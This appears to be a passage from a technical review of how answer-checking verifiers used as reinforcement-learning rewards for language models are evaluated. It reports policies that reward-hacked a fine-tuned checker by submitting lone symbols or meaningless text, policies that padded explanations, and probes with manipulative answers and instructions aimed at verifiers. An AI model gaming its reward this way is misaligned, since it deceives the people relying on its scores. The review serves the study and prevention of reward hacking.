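| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The rules missed more correct answers on harder and more varied datasets. In one case, they rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. Their TPR was also lower for the two DeepSeek models than for the weaker models, partly because the stronger models solved problems with more complicated answers. The paper's headline figure of 86% matches Verl's average on the four maths datasets, while the other two checkers averaged 92% to 93%.

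High precision on ordinary answers doesn't rule out systematic false acceptances. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a checker that accepted every tested off-by-one answer for numbers of at least 10,000, and none for smaller numbers. The checker allowed a fixed relative error, and being off by one on 10,000 is an error of only 0.01%.

### Rechecking what the rules reject

Huang and colleagues combined the Hugging Face checker with a language model. If the rules accept an answer, it earns the reward. If they reject it, the model compares it with the reference answer and makes the final decision. The combined error rates are

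TPR = TPR_rules + (1 − TPR_rules) · TPR_model

FPR = FPR_rules + (1 − FPR_rules) · FPR_model,

where the model's rates apply only to answers that the rules rejected. On DeepScaleR, for example, the rules accepted 93.5% of correct answers. A model that recovers half of the rest raises the TPR to about 96.8%.

Having the model recheck answers that the rules reject can also raise the false positive rate, but can't lower it. The rules don't protect against nonsense that fools the model, because any nonsense they reject still goes to the model.

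The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR using GRPO without a drift penalty. All three rechecking models in the table have 1.5 billion parameters. The untuned one is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the fine-tuned one is the same model after training on labelled verdicts, and general-verifier is a model that another group trained to check answers. The static figures are averages over the four maths datasets. The last column is the policy's average score on six maths tests, which was 41.0 before training.

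| Rechecking model | Precision on rejected answers | TPR on rejected answers | Combined precision | Combined TPR | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules alone) | – | – | 99% | 93% | 55.0 |
| Untuned | 68% | 49% | 98% | 96% | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 98% | 97% | 55.6 |
| General-verifier | 90% | 86% | 99% | 99% | 57.0 |

General-verifier was far better than the untuned model at rechecking answers, but the policy trained with it scored 0.3 points lower. With only one training run for each checker, that difference could easily be noise. The results don't show that the higher static scores either helped or harmed training.

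Average error rates also don't easily explain the gain from adding the untuned model. Huang and colleagues don't report FPR, but it can be roughly estimated from the precision of their random-guessing baseline, which equals the share of rejected answers that were correct, about 17%. This implies that the untuned model accepted about 5% of the wrong answers it rechecked, and general-verifier about 2%. Youden's J is then about 0.9 for the rules, with or without the untuned model, and 0.96 with general-verifier. By this estimate, adding the untuned model raised the FPR about as much as the TPR, yet the policy gained 2.3 points.

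One possible reason is that false rejections cluster on problems whose reference answers the rules can't parse, so those problems provide no training signal. A model that accepts some of the correct answers restores the signal there. A few false acceptances scattered over other problems only weaken the signal.

### The collapse after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues made the fine-tuned checker by having the untuned model judge answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR questions that were not in the static test. They kept the roughly 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's and trained the model on them. This raised precision and TPR on the rejected answers, as the table shows.

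During training, the researchers regularly compared the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts on answers to 1,000 training questions. After about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned checker's rewards jumped while the share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text. Such answers are too rare in an ordinary test set to affect the checker's accuracy.

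The policy's average of 55.6 does not reflect this collapse because the table lists the best checkpoint from each run. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest reward would have picked one from after the collapse. Even the best checkpoint scored only 0.6 points higher than the policy trained with the rules alone.

The fine-tuned checker's advantage in static tests was smaller on DeepScaleR, the dataset used for training, than on average. Fine-tuning raised its TPR on rejected answers from 50% to 58% but lowered its precision from 70% to 69%. The sample was probably small, since random guessing accepted only 30% of the correct answers rather than the expected 50%. The two checkers were therefore nearly tied on the most relevant static test, and nobody could have predicted from those scores that one of them would fail.

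### Another maths dataset and a science dataset

The latest version of the paper adds results from training on Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset of questions from science and other fields. The researchers evaluated the policies trained on Skywork-OR1 on the same six maths tests, and those trained on WebInstruct-Verified on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. They did not repeat the run with the untuned model.

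| Checker | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned checker's rewards also diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, so the collapse on DeepScaleR is less likely to have been an unlucky run.

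General-verifier did best on both datasets, which fits its static scores. But its lead over the rules on GPQA-Diamond is only about seven of the 198 questions. General-verifier and WebInstruct-Verified come from the same group, so the checker may suit that dataset's questions unusually well.

### Resistance to nonsense answers

Huang and colleagues also measured how often 16 verifiers accepted nonsensical or manipulative answers to 471 DeepScaleR questions. The answers covered 13 broad types, including the two that the policy had learned during training.

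Two verifiers from the xVerify family, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of answers of any type in the main results. The fine-tuned checker, which writes its reasoning first, accepted 11% to 35%, depending on the type, and general-verifier accepted 4% to 29%. Static accuracy did not reveal this difference, since the smaller xVerify model had a precision of 79% and a TPR of 62% on the rejected answers, close to the fine-tuned checker's 73% and 62%.

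The researchers suggest that a misleading answer can influence a verifier's written reasoning and therefore its verdict. This is plausible, but the verifiers also had different training data. Written reasoning alone doesn't make a verifier easy to fool, since Qwen2.5-72B wrote out its reasoning and accepted at most 1.3% of any type of misleading answer in the main results.

The probe did not predict exactly which checker the policy would exploit. The untuned model accepted 21% of the meaningless text and 24% of the symbols, but its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. After fine-tuning, the model accepted 11% of the meaningless text and 30% of the symbols, and the policy learned to exploit both. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy could have exploited the untuned model too. An average over many nonsense answers may also be the wrong measure, because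 a policy can exploit a checker with a single answer that works nearly every time.

In another training run, the researchers used the larger xVerify model to recheck rejected answers. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts. Accuracy on AIME 2024, the only benchmark reported for this run, rose to 21.7% by the end, compared with 15.3% to 20.4% at the best checkpoints of the other DeepScaleR runs. This supports using a verdict-only model, although xVerify also had much better static scores than the untuned model.

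### Evidence that better checkers train better policies

Yan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about static accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a set of maths problems, using five of the verifiers they had tested on VerifyBench. Because VerifyBench has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, its accuracies convert directly to J.

| Verifier | VerifyBench accuracy | J |
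|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| math-verify | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |

The two most accurate verifiers produced clear gains on three maths tests, while some weaker ones could make the policy worse than it was before training. Yan and colleagues present the results as training curves and don't calculate a correlation.

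They found the same pattern when they used verifiers to select training examples. Each verifier filtered 64 answers per question from a maths model, and they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers it accepted. Training on answers selected by gpt-oss-20b consistently gave better results than training on those selected by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 73.1% on VerifyBench.

*PRIME* (2026) reports an even closer relationship. Its benchmark tests verifiers on maths and engineering answers, including whether the reasoning supports the result. Verifier accuracy on this benchmark explained 94% of the variation in the final scores of 8-billion-parameter policies and 92% for 14-billion-parameter policies, though only a small selection of verifiers was compared. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the average score of Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 24.8% to 47.1%.

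The choice of benchmark still affected how well accuracy predicted training results. In the same experiment, the policy reached 42.2% with Qwen3-4B as the verifier and 40.7% with CompassVerifier-32B. The two verifiers score almost the same on VerifyBench, 92.0% and 92.6%. On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of answers on which strong verifiers disagreed, Qwen3-4B scores 72.4% and CompassVerifier 87.9%. A verifier that rejected every answer would score 70.9% on that set, because most of the answers are wrong.

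*CoSineVerifier* (2025) also reports that stronger checkers produced policies that scored higher on AIME 2024 and 2025. Its developers were comparing their own checker with a weaker one, math-verify.

### Gains from fewer false rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) focused on correct answers that rule-based checkers reject. They collected four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and examined 226,000 that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of them by hand and confirmed all but one.

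This figure is the share of rejected answers that are correct, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker accepted most of the other answers, and they were correct, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones, close to the rate Huang and colleagues measured on maths.

False rejections had a larger effect on which problems the policy could learn from. Early in training, the rules marked all eight sampled answers wrong for 50% of problems, compared with 35% when language models graded the same answers. Grading with language models therefore let the policy learn from some problems that the rules had counted as unsolved.

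TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers the rules reject and returns only "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 questions, using either the rules alone or the rules with TinyV. Adding TinyV raised the average score from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and increased computation by about 6%.

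Most of the first policy's gain came from HardVerify-Math, a test of questions whose answers are hard for rules to check. The policy gained 10.0 points on that test but an average of only 0.2 on the other three. The second policy gained 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and an average of 1.6 on the others. The researchers had also chosen training questions on which the rules rejected correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

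A version of TinyV that wrote out an analysis before its verdict trained policies about equally well but took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

### Why the findings differ

Yan and colleagues trained with verifiers whose J on VerifyBench ranged from 0.22 to 0.90, whereas the combinations Huang and colleagues used all scored about 0.9 or above on their test set. A benchmark can separate bad verifiers from good ones without ranking the good ones correctly, as the experiments on reward models also showed.

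The test sets differed too. The Hugging Face checker, math-verify, had a J of only 0.34 on VerifyBench but about 0.9 on the four maths datasets. VerifyBench includes many multiple-choice and free-text answers, and math-verify judged little more than half of these correctly. On numerical answers it was more accurate than Qwen3-1.7B (85.6% against 83.2%), although Qwen3-1.7B was 14 points better overall. Ranking the two by overall score therefore puts them in the wrong order for training on problems with numerical answers.

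A better checker helps more when a rule-based one would reject more correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rule-based and model-based checkers on two training sets. The choice of checker made little difference on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference on a collection whose answers are complex mathematical objects. The small effect on DeepScaleR is also a reason to be cautious about the 2.3-point gain Huang and colleagues found there, which came from single runs.

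Short training runs can miss checker errors that a policy would eventually exploit. TinyV is also a fine-tuned checker, but the policies trained with it did not collapse. Its verdict-only format may have helped. Each policy also wrote only about 480,000 answers during training, while the policy that exploited the other fine-tuned checker had written about 3.7 million by the time its rewards diverged.

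*Cooper* (2025) updates a learned checker along with the policy during training, using answers that pass rule-based checks as reliable examples of correct ones, and reports less reward hacking. The checker scored 89.4% on VerifyBench before these updates began, so the score doesn't measure the accuracy of the updated checker.

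## Testing verifiers by the policies optimized against them

Huang and colleagues compared their fine-tuned maths checker's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training, and so discovered that the policy was exploiting the checker. Few evaluations monitor a verifier during training in this way. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, argues that verifiers should be judged by how much they improve the trained policy. But it finds that researchers rarely report both a verifier's agreement with a reference and the gain from training with it, and that nobody has yet measured how far the two diverge for robots.

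Several tests cost more than a fixed test set but less than full training. The table lists them roughly in order of cost.

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-problem ranking | Several graded answers per problem from the target policy | Scores that mostly track difficulty | Rare errors, and answers the policy doesn't write yet |
| Best-of-n curve | At least n graded answers per problem | Accuracy that levels off or falls as n grows | Effects of training |
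| Reward variance | Verifier scores for groups of answers, plus grades to separate signal from error | Problems that provide no training signal | Changes once the policy moves |
| Robustness probes | Answers written to fool the verifier | Known weaknesses | Weaknesses nobody thought of |
| Short audited run | Some training and a reference grader | Slow learning and errors the policy exploits early | Errors it exploits later |
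| Full audited runs | Complete training with several seeds | The result in one setting | Results for other policies and algorithms |

### Ranking programs by the same model

Aletheia, a testbed for verifiers that judge programs without running them, shows how much a carefully designed ranking test can predict. To build it, Venkatkrishna and colleagues had language models write programs for 4,903 competition problems and measured what share of the test cases each program passed. Each item is a list of two to five programs by the same model for the same problem, only one of which passes every test.

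The verifiers trained on lists of programs written by weaker models, in which the wrong programs passed at most half the tests. Four evaluation sets used other problems. One resembled the training data, and another contained programs by stronger models. In a third, the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. In the fourth, edits made wrong programs look better or the correct one look worse. The table shows top-1 accuracy for the best training recipe at each size, with Kendall's tau-b in brackets. Guessing gives 32.1% and a tau of zero.

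| Verifier size | Similar to training | Stronger models | Nearly correct programs | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% (0.27) | 46.1% (0.24) | 40.7% (0.09) | 41.0% (0.16) |
| 7 billion | 74.8% (0.52) | 67.3% (0.46) | 53.1% (0.20) | 65.0% (0.46) |
| 14 billion | 88.0% (0.60) | 83.7% (0.60) | 66.8% (0.31) | 83.7% (0.57) |

Nearly correct programs caused the largest drop for all three verifiers and changed which training recipe looked best. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained by DPO, which used about a fifth of the compute per step, was 6.7 points behind the full recipe on average but 0.7 points ahead on nearly correct programs.

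Venkatkrishna and colleagues then checked whether the scores predict reranking. They had 21 verifiers choose among 16 programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for each of 1,055 newer problems. Picking at random gave a correct program 15.6% of the time, and picking a correct program whenever one existed would have given 26.2%. The verifiers scored from 16.6% to 24.8%, closing 9% to 87% of that gap. Reranking performance differed by a statistically significant amount for 37 pairs of verifiers. Tau on Aletheia ranked all 37 pairs correctly and top-1 accuracy ranked 35 correctly, compared with 34 and 29 for the overall scores on two public reward-model benchmarks.

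This is good evidence that a fixed test can predict reranking performance when it compares one model's answers to the same problem. It is weaker evidence about new policies, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was one of the models that wrote the programs the verifiers were trained on. The researchers use tau as a stand-in for usefulness in reinforcement learning, but they didn't train any policies with these verifiers.

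Tau can also mislead when a verifier often fails to give a readable verdict, because it leaves those cases out, while top-1 accuracy counts them as wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained by DPO gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. On nearly correct programs, it had the highest tau of the three main recipes at its size, yet it picked the right program only 23.4% of the time, worse than guessing.

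### Best-of-n curves

A best-of-n curve shows how the accuracy of the selected answer changes with the number of samples. A developer can draw the whole curve from one pool of N graded answers per problem. If the verifier's scores have no ties, its i-th ranked answer comes first in a random subset of n answers with probability

C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the correct answers gives best-of-n accuracy on that problem. In the cable problem, the correct answers rank second and third of four, so best-of-2 accuracy is 2/6 + 1/6, or 50%.

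Frick and colleagues summarize such curves by their highest point, their value at 32 samples, and the average squared gap from perfect selection. If a curve ends well below its peak, sampling beyond the peak made results worse, as happened with many of their reward models on a set of programming tasks. The pool should contain at least as many answers as the developer plans to sample, because verifiers that perform equally well with few samples can differ widely with more.

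Grading a large pool of answers takes a lot of human work when the answers are proofs. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge whether a written proof is valid, then tested them by best-of-n, which the paper calls best-of-k. The test used 18 competition problems with 48 proofs each. Two undergraduates labelled every proof and a third settled disagreements. The grading took about 90 hours for all 864 proofs.

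The trained 8-billion-parameter verifier selected better proofs than its base model did and was competitive with commercial models. It was also more accurate on a fixed set of 238 proofs, at 76.8% compared with 71.6%, so the fixed-set test and the reranking test agreed about which of the two was better. The published breakdown by type of error implies that both models accepted about 90% of valid proofs, while training lowered the share of invalid proofs accepted from about 56% to 43%. Even at the lower rate, on a problem where one proof in ten is valid, only about 19% of accepted proofs would be valid.

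The right-hand end of the curve is also very uncertain because there are only 18 problems. Best-of-48 uses the entire pool, so it gives one outcome per problem, and a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. Reducing this error would require more problems, since more proofs per problem would only extend the curve.

### Choosing an answer or solving the problem again

A verifier can raise best-of-n accuracy by solving the problem itself and picking the answer that matches its own. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measures how much the candidate answers add by computing the Selection Increment, which is a verifier's accuracy when choosing among candidates minus the same model's accuracy when it answers without seeing them.

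The main test used 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos, each answered eight times by Qwen3.5-27B. A random pick was right 55.6% of the time, the majority vote 58.9% and perfect selection 78.8%. The last two columns of the table are in percentage points.

| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing among eight | Selection Increment | Margin over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
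| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The Selection Increment is largest for the worst verifier because that model gets so few questions right on its own, so it should be used to explain a gain, not to rank verifiers. When Muse Spark chose among candidate answers on TempCompass, another video test, it was right 87.2% of the time, 7.9 points better than the majority vote. It was right about 88.3% of the time without the candidates, so asking it directly would have worked better.

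Some of the apparent gain also came from answers that weren't among the candidates. Counting only correct picks from the candidate list lowered Muse Spark's accuracy on TempCompass to 83.3% and cut its margin over the vote roughly in half. GPT-5.6 Sol's margin on the main test fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, where a verifier can pick an option that isn't among the candidate answers. A verifier that only scores candidates can't do that, but it may still solve the problem itself and compare its answer with theirs. A best-of-n test should therefore report the accuracy of the majority vote and of the verifier's own answers, along with the accuracy of the answers it selects.

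### Reward variance, probes and reward distance

To test a verifier for training, a developer can score groups of answers from the target policy and count the groups in which every answer gets the same reward. On graded answers, the covariance between reward and correctness helps distinguish useful variation in reward from errors. The developer can also test answers that the policy seldom writes, such as empty answers, padding or instructions addressed to the verifier. The average advantage of answers containing a suspected trigger phrase gives some idea of whether the policy will learn to exploit that phrase.

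*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares such tests with the results of training. To explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, a 4-billion-parameter policy had to name the features that decided the outcome. Because the rules were programs, the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered. The true reward combined the share of cited features that mattered with the share of the features in a sufficient explanation that the policy cited.

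Before training, the researchers built explanations with known faults for 60 requests and measured selection error, how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained a policy against each verifier for 150 steps while the exact verifier scored every answer. The untrained policy's true reward was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from different seeds.

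| What the verifier rewards | Average distance from true reward | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact target | 0 | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The target, with some similar features merged | 0.034 | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.090 | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.239 | 20.8% | 0.667 |
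| The right decision only | 0.629 | 50.4% | 0.714 |

Training with either of the two verifiers that ignored extra features led the policy to pad its explanations, and its true reward fell. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision performed at chance in the selection test, yet the policy trained with it ended no worse than the policies trained with the other two. Almost every answer already had the right decision, so this verifier provided no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

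Selection error alone therefore could not have predicted the order of the results. The researchers also used the direction of the errors and a short pilot that measured how often all the rewards were equal. Together, these indicated whether a policy would learn to pad, stop learning or improve normally. The size of the damage did not replicate in other setups, so the tests predict the kind of failure better than its severity.

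Researchers had earlier tried to compare rewards without any training. EPIC, which Gleave and others proposed in 2021, removes differences between two reward functions that cannot affect which policy is best, then calculates

√((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the remaining rewards over a chosen set of cases. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and 1 if they are exact opposites. For single answers to a problem, the removed differences are constants added to every answer's reward, so EPIC is close to a within-problem correlation. A small distance limits how much a policy can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, but the guarantee depends on how well the chosen cases cover the answers that policy will write. EPIC therefore doesn't avoid the main weakness of a fixed test set.

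### What training runs have found

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of verifiers by the policies they train, and used more than 11,000 H100 GPU-hours. The tasks were medical, legal and financial questions, and the verifiers judged whether each answer met a list of criteria. The researchers screened 52 models on answers from Qwen3-8B, chose 12 as verifiers and trained Qwen3 policies against them with GRPO. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference graders.

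Agreement with the reference graders identified some bad verifiers but did not reliably rank the others. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement by F1, which combines precision and TPR. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.76, but the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them both scored 0.34. Qwen3-8B also had an F1 of about 0.76 when judging the answers of a policy that started as a copy of itself, but training lowered that policy's score. On the mixed medical set, GPT-oss-20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok 4.20.

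In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the more accurate of two verifiers did produce the better policy. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference graders on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving. These two verifiers differed in accuracy much more than the two Gemma models did.

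Training runs can also show how quickly a policy learns. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced a judge's single score with an average of 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. This raised pairwise accuracy on command-line tasks from 73.1% to 77.5%. As a training reward, the verifier improved sample efficiency by a factor of about 1.1 on maths and 1.8 on robot tasks, where the final success rate was also higher. The accuracy test used different tasks, so the results don't show how much of the faster learning came from better ranking. Faster early learning doesn't rule out a later collapse.

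### A protocol for an audited run

The steps below compare candidate verifiers under the same conditions.

1. Fix the starting policy, the training problems and all training settings, including the number of steps. Set aside audit problems that do not appear in training.
2. Train the policy against each verifier with the same three or more random seeds. If the reference grader is cheap enough, also train with it as the reward, to show how much a better verifier could gain.
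3. At regular intervals, have the policy answer a sample of audit problems. Score the answers with the verifier and the reference grader, and hide the verifier's verdicts from any human graders.
4. Plot the verifier's average reward and true correctness against the number of training steps. If reward keeps rising while correctness levels off or falls, read the newly accepted answers.
5. Measure TPR and FPR again on the trained policy's answers.
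6. Compare the final policies' true correctness on a second set of unused problems, with an interval that reflects differences between seeds.

Step 3 needs the reference grader because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the verifier's rewards alone can't show whether accepted answers are correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides a useful additional measure. It takes the criteria that, according to the verifier, a policy has just learned to satisfy, and reports the share that the reference panel rejects. This measure focuses on what training has changed, whereas an overall FPR can hide a new problem among many old errors.

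Developers should also decide in advance which checkpoint to compare, since choosing each run's best one hides late collapses. If the runs have different lengths, developers should compare them at a step they all reached, as Hou did.

To save grading, a developer can grade random samples of accepted and rejected answers separately. Let a be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, u the share of accepted answers that are correct, and v the share of rejected answers that are correct. Then

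true correctness p = a·u + (1 − a)·v

TPR = a·u / p

FPR = a·(1 − u) / (1 − p).

This works even when the verifier accepts almost everything, a case in which a simple random sample would contain few rejected answers.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a fixed test set has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Verifier C accepts 97% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones, so it is 97% accurate. Verifier D accepts 88% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, so it is 93% accurate. The developer doesn't know that C accepts nearly any answer that ends by claiming to have checked the result twice. Such answers are rare in the test set.

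The developer trains the same policy against each verifier with three seeds. The table shows the averages.

| Step | C: accepted | C: correct | C: FPR | D: accepted | D: correct | D: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 40% | 3% | 36% | 40% | 2% |
| 100 | 54% | 52% | 8% | 46% | 50% | 2% |
| 200 | 71% | 55% | 40% | 53% | 57% | 3% |
| 300 | 91% | 47% | 85% | 57% | 61% | 3% |

At step 100, the policy trained with C is 2 points ahead, so a short run would have matched the ranking from the fixed test set. Only the rising false positive rate suggests that the order might change. By step 300, the policy trained with D is 14 points ahead. If the three final results are 44%, 47% and 50% with C, and 60%, 61% and 62% with D, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 21 points.

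Suppose the developer grades 200 of the answers C accepts at step 300 and finds 101 correct, then grades 200 that it rejects and finds 21 correct. The formulas give a true correctness rate of 47%, a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 85%. Youden's J has fallen from 0.94 to 0.13, although C would still score 97% on the original test set.

### Cost and seed noise

Full runs are expensive, but an audit can be small. The access-rule experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* ran on a laptop and a single older graphics processor. Reference grading can cost more than the verifier itself. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded for medical answers, grading 96,000 training answers would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B, while grading a sample of 5,000 with Opus would cost about $670. An audit can therefore use a grader that is too expensive to supply every reward.

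Detecting a small difference between verifiers takes many training runs. If repeated runs with one verifier have a standard deviation of 1 point, three seeds per verifier give a 95% margin of about 2.3 points on the difference between two verifiers. Ten seeds reduce the margin to about 0.9 points. The nine matched reward models in the *RewardBench 2* experiment produced policies within 1.2 points of one another, so ranking the models by their policies would take a great many runs, and differences that small may not be worth measuring for a developer.

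### Dependence on the policy, algorithm and grader

Venkatkrishna and colleagues object that a trained policy's improvement is a poor measure of reward quality because it also depends on what the policy could already do and how well the training algorithm worked, and some policies improve even with random rewards. This objection is strong if the aim is to give a verifier one general score. It matters much less to a developer training a particular policy, who cares about the combined effect of the verifier, policy and algorithm.

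An audit result may not carry over even to another policy from the same family. With LFM2 24B as the verifier, Qwen3-8B finished above its untrained score on the harder medical questions, while Qwen3-1.7B finished far below its own. An audit on a small policy could therefore reject a verifier that a larger policy can use. It could also accept a verifier that fails with a larger policy, which may exploit errors that the smaller one can't. Repeating the audit with a second policy would test whether the result carries over, but would take twice the compute.

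The reference grader makes mistakes too. Random mistakes shrink the measured difference between two policies, on average, to the grader's J times its true size, but don't change its direction. Systematic mistakes that the grader shares with one verifier are worse, because a policy that learns to exploit them scores higher under both. Using three graders from different companies, as Plesner and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Two experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

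Repeated use also weakens the audit. If ten equally good verifiers each get three runs, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer will land about 0.9 points above the true average by luck. Developers who revise a verifier after every audit may also fit it to the audit's policy, problems and grader. A final comparison with new problems and seeds corrects for the luck, and it should include the runner-up.

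### When to start with a static test

A static test is the sensible first filter when there are many candidate verifiers of very different quality. It can remove those that are near chance, give unreadable verdicts or fail on the kind of answers the task requires. Testing on the target policy's own answers, as in the screening of 52 models, makes the filter more relevant with little extra effort.

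The cutoff should be lenient. In that study, a minimum F1 of 0.6 on the harder medical questions would have removed LFM2 24B, which scored 0.54 and trained weak policies. A minimum of 0.8 would also have removed Gemma 4 26B, one of the best training verifiers. No cutoff could have kept Gemma 4 26B and reliably excluded Qwen3-8B, because their F1 scores were almost the same.

A developer who is reranking with a small n and a fixed policy may not need any test beyond graded samples. Best-of-n accuracy on those samples directly measures the intended use, as long as the problems resemble the ones users will submit.
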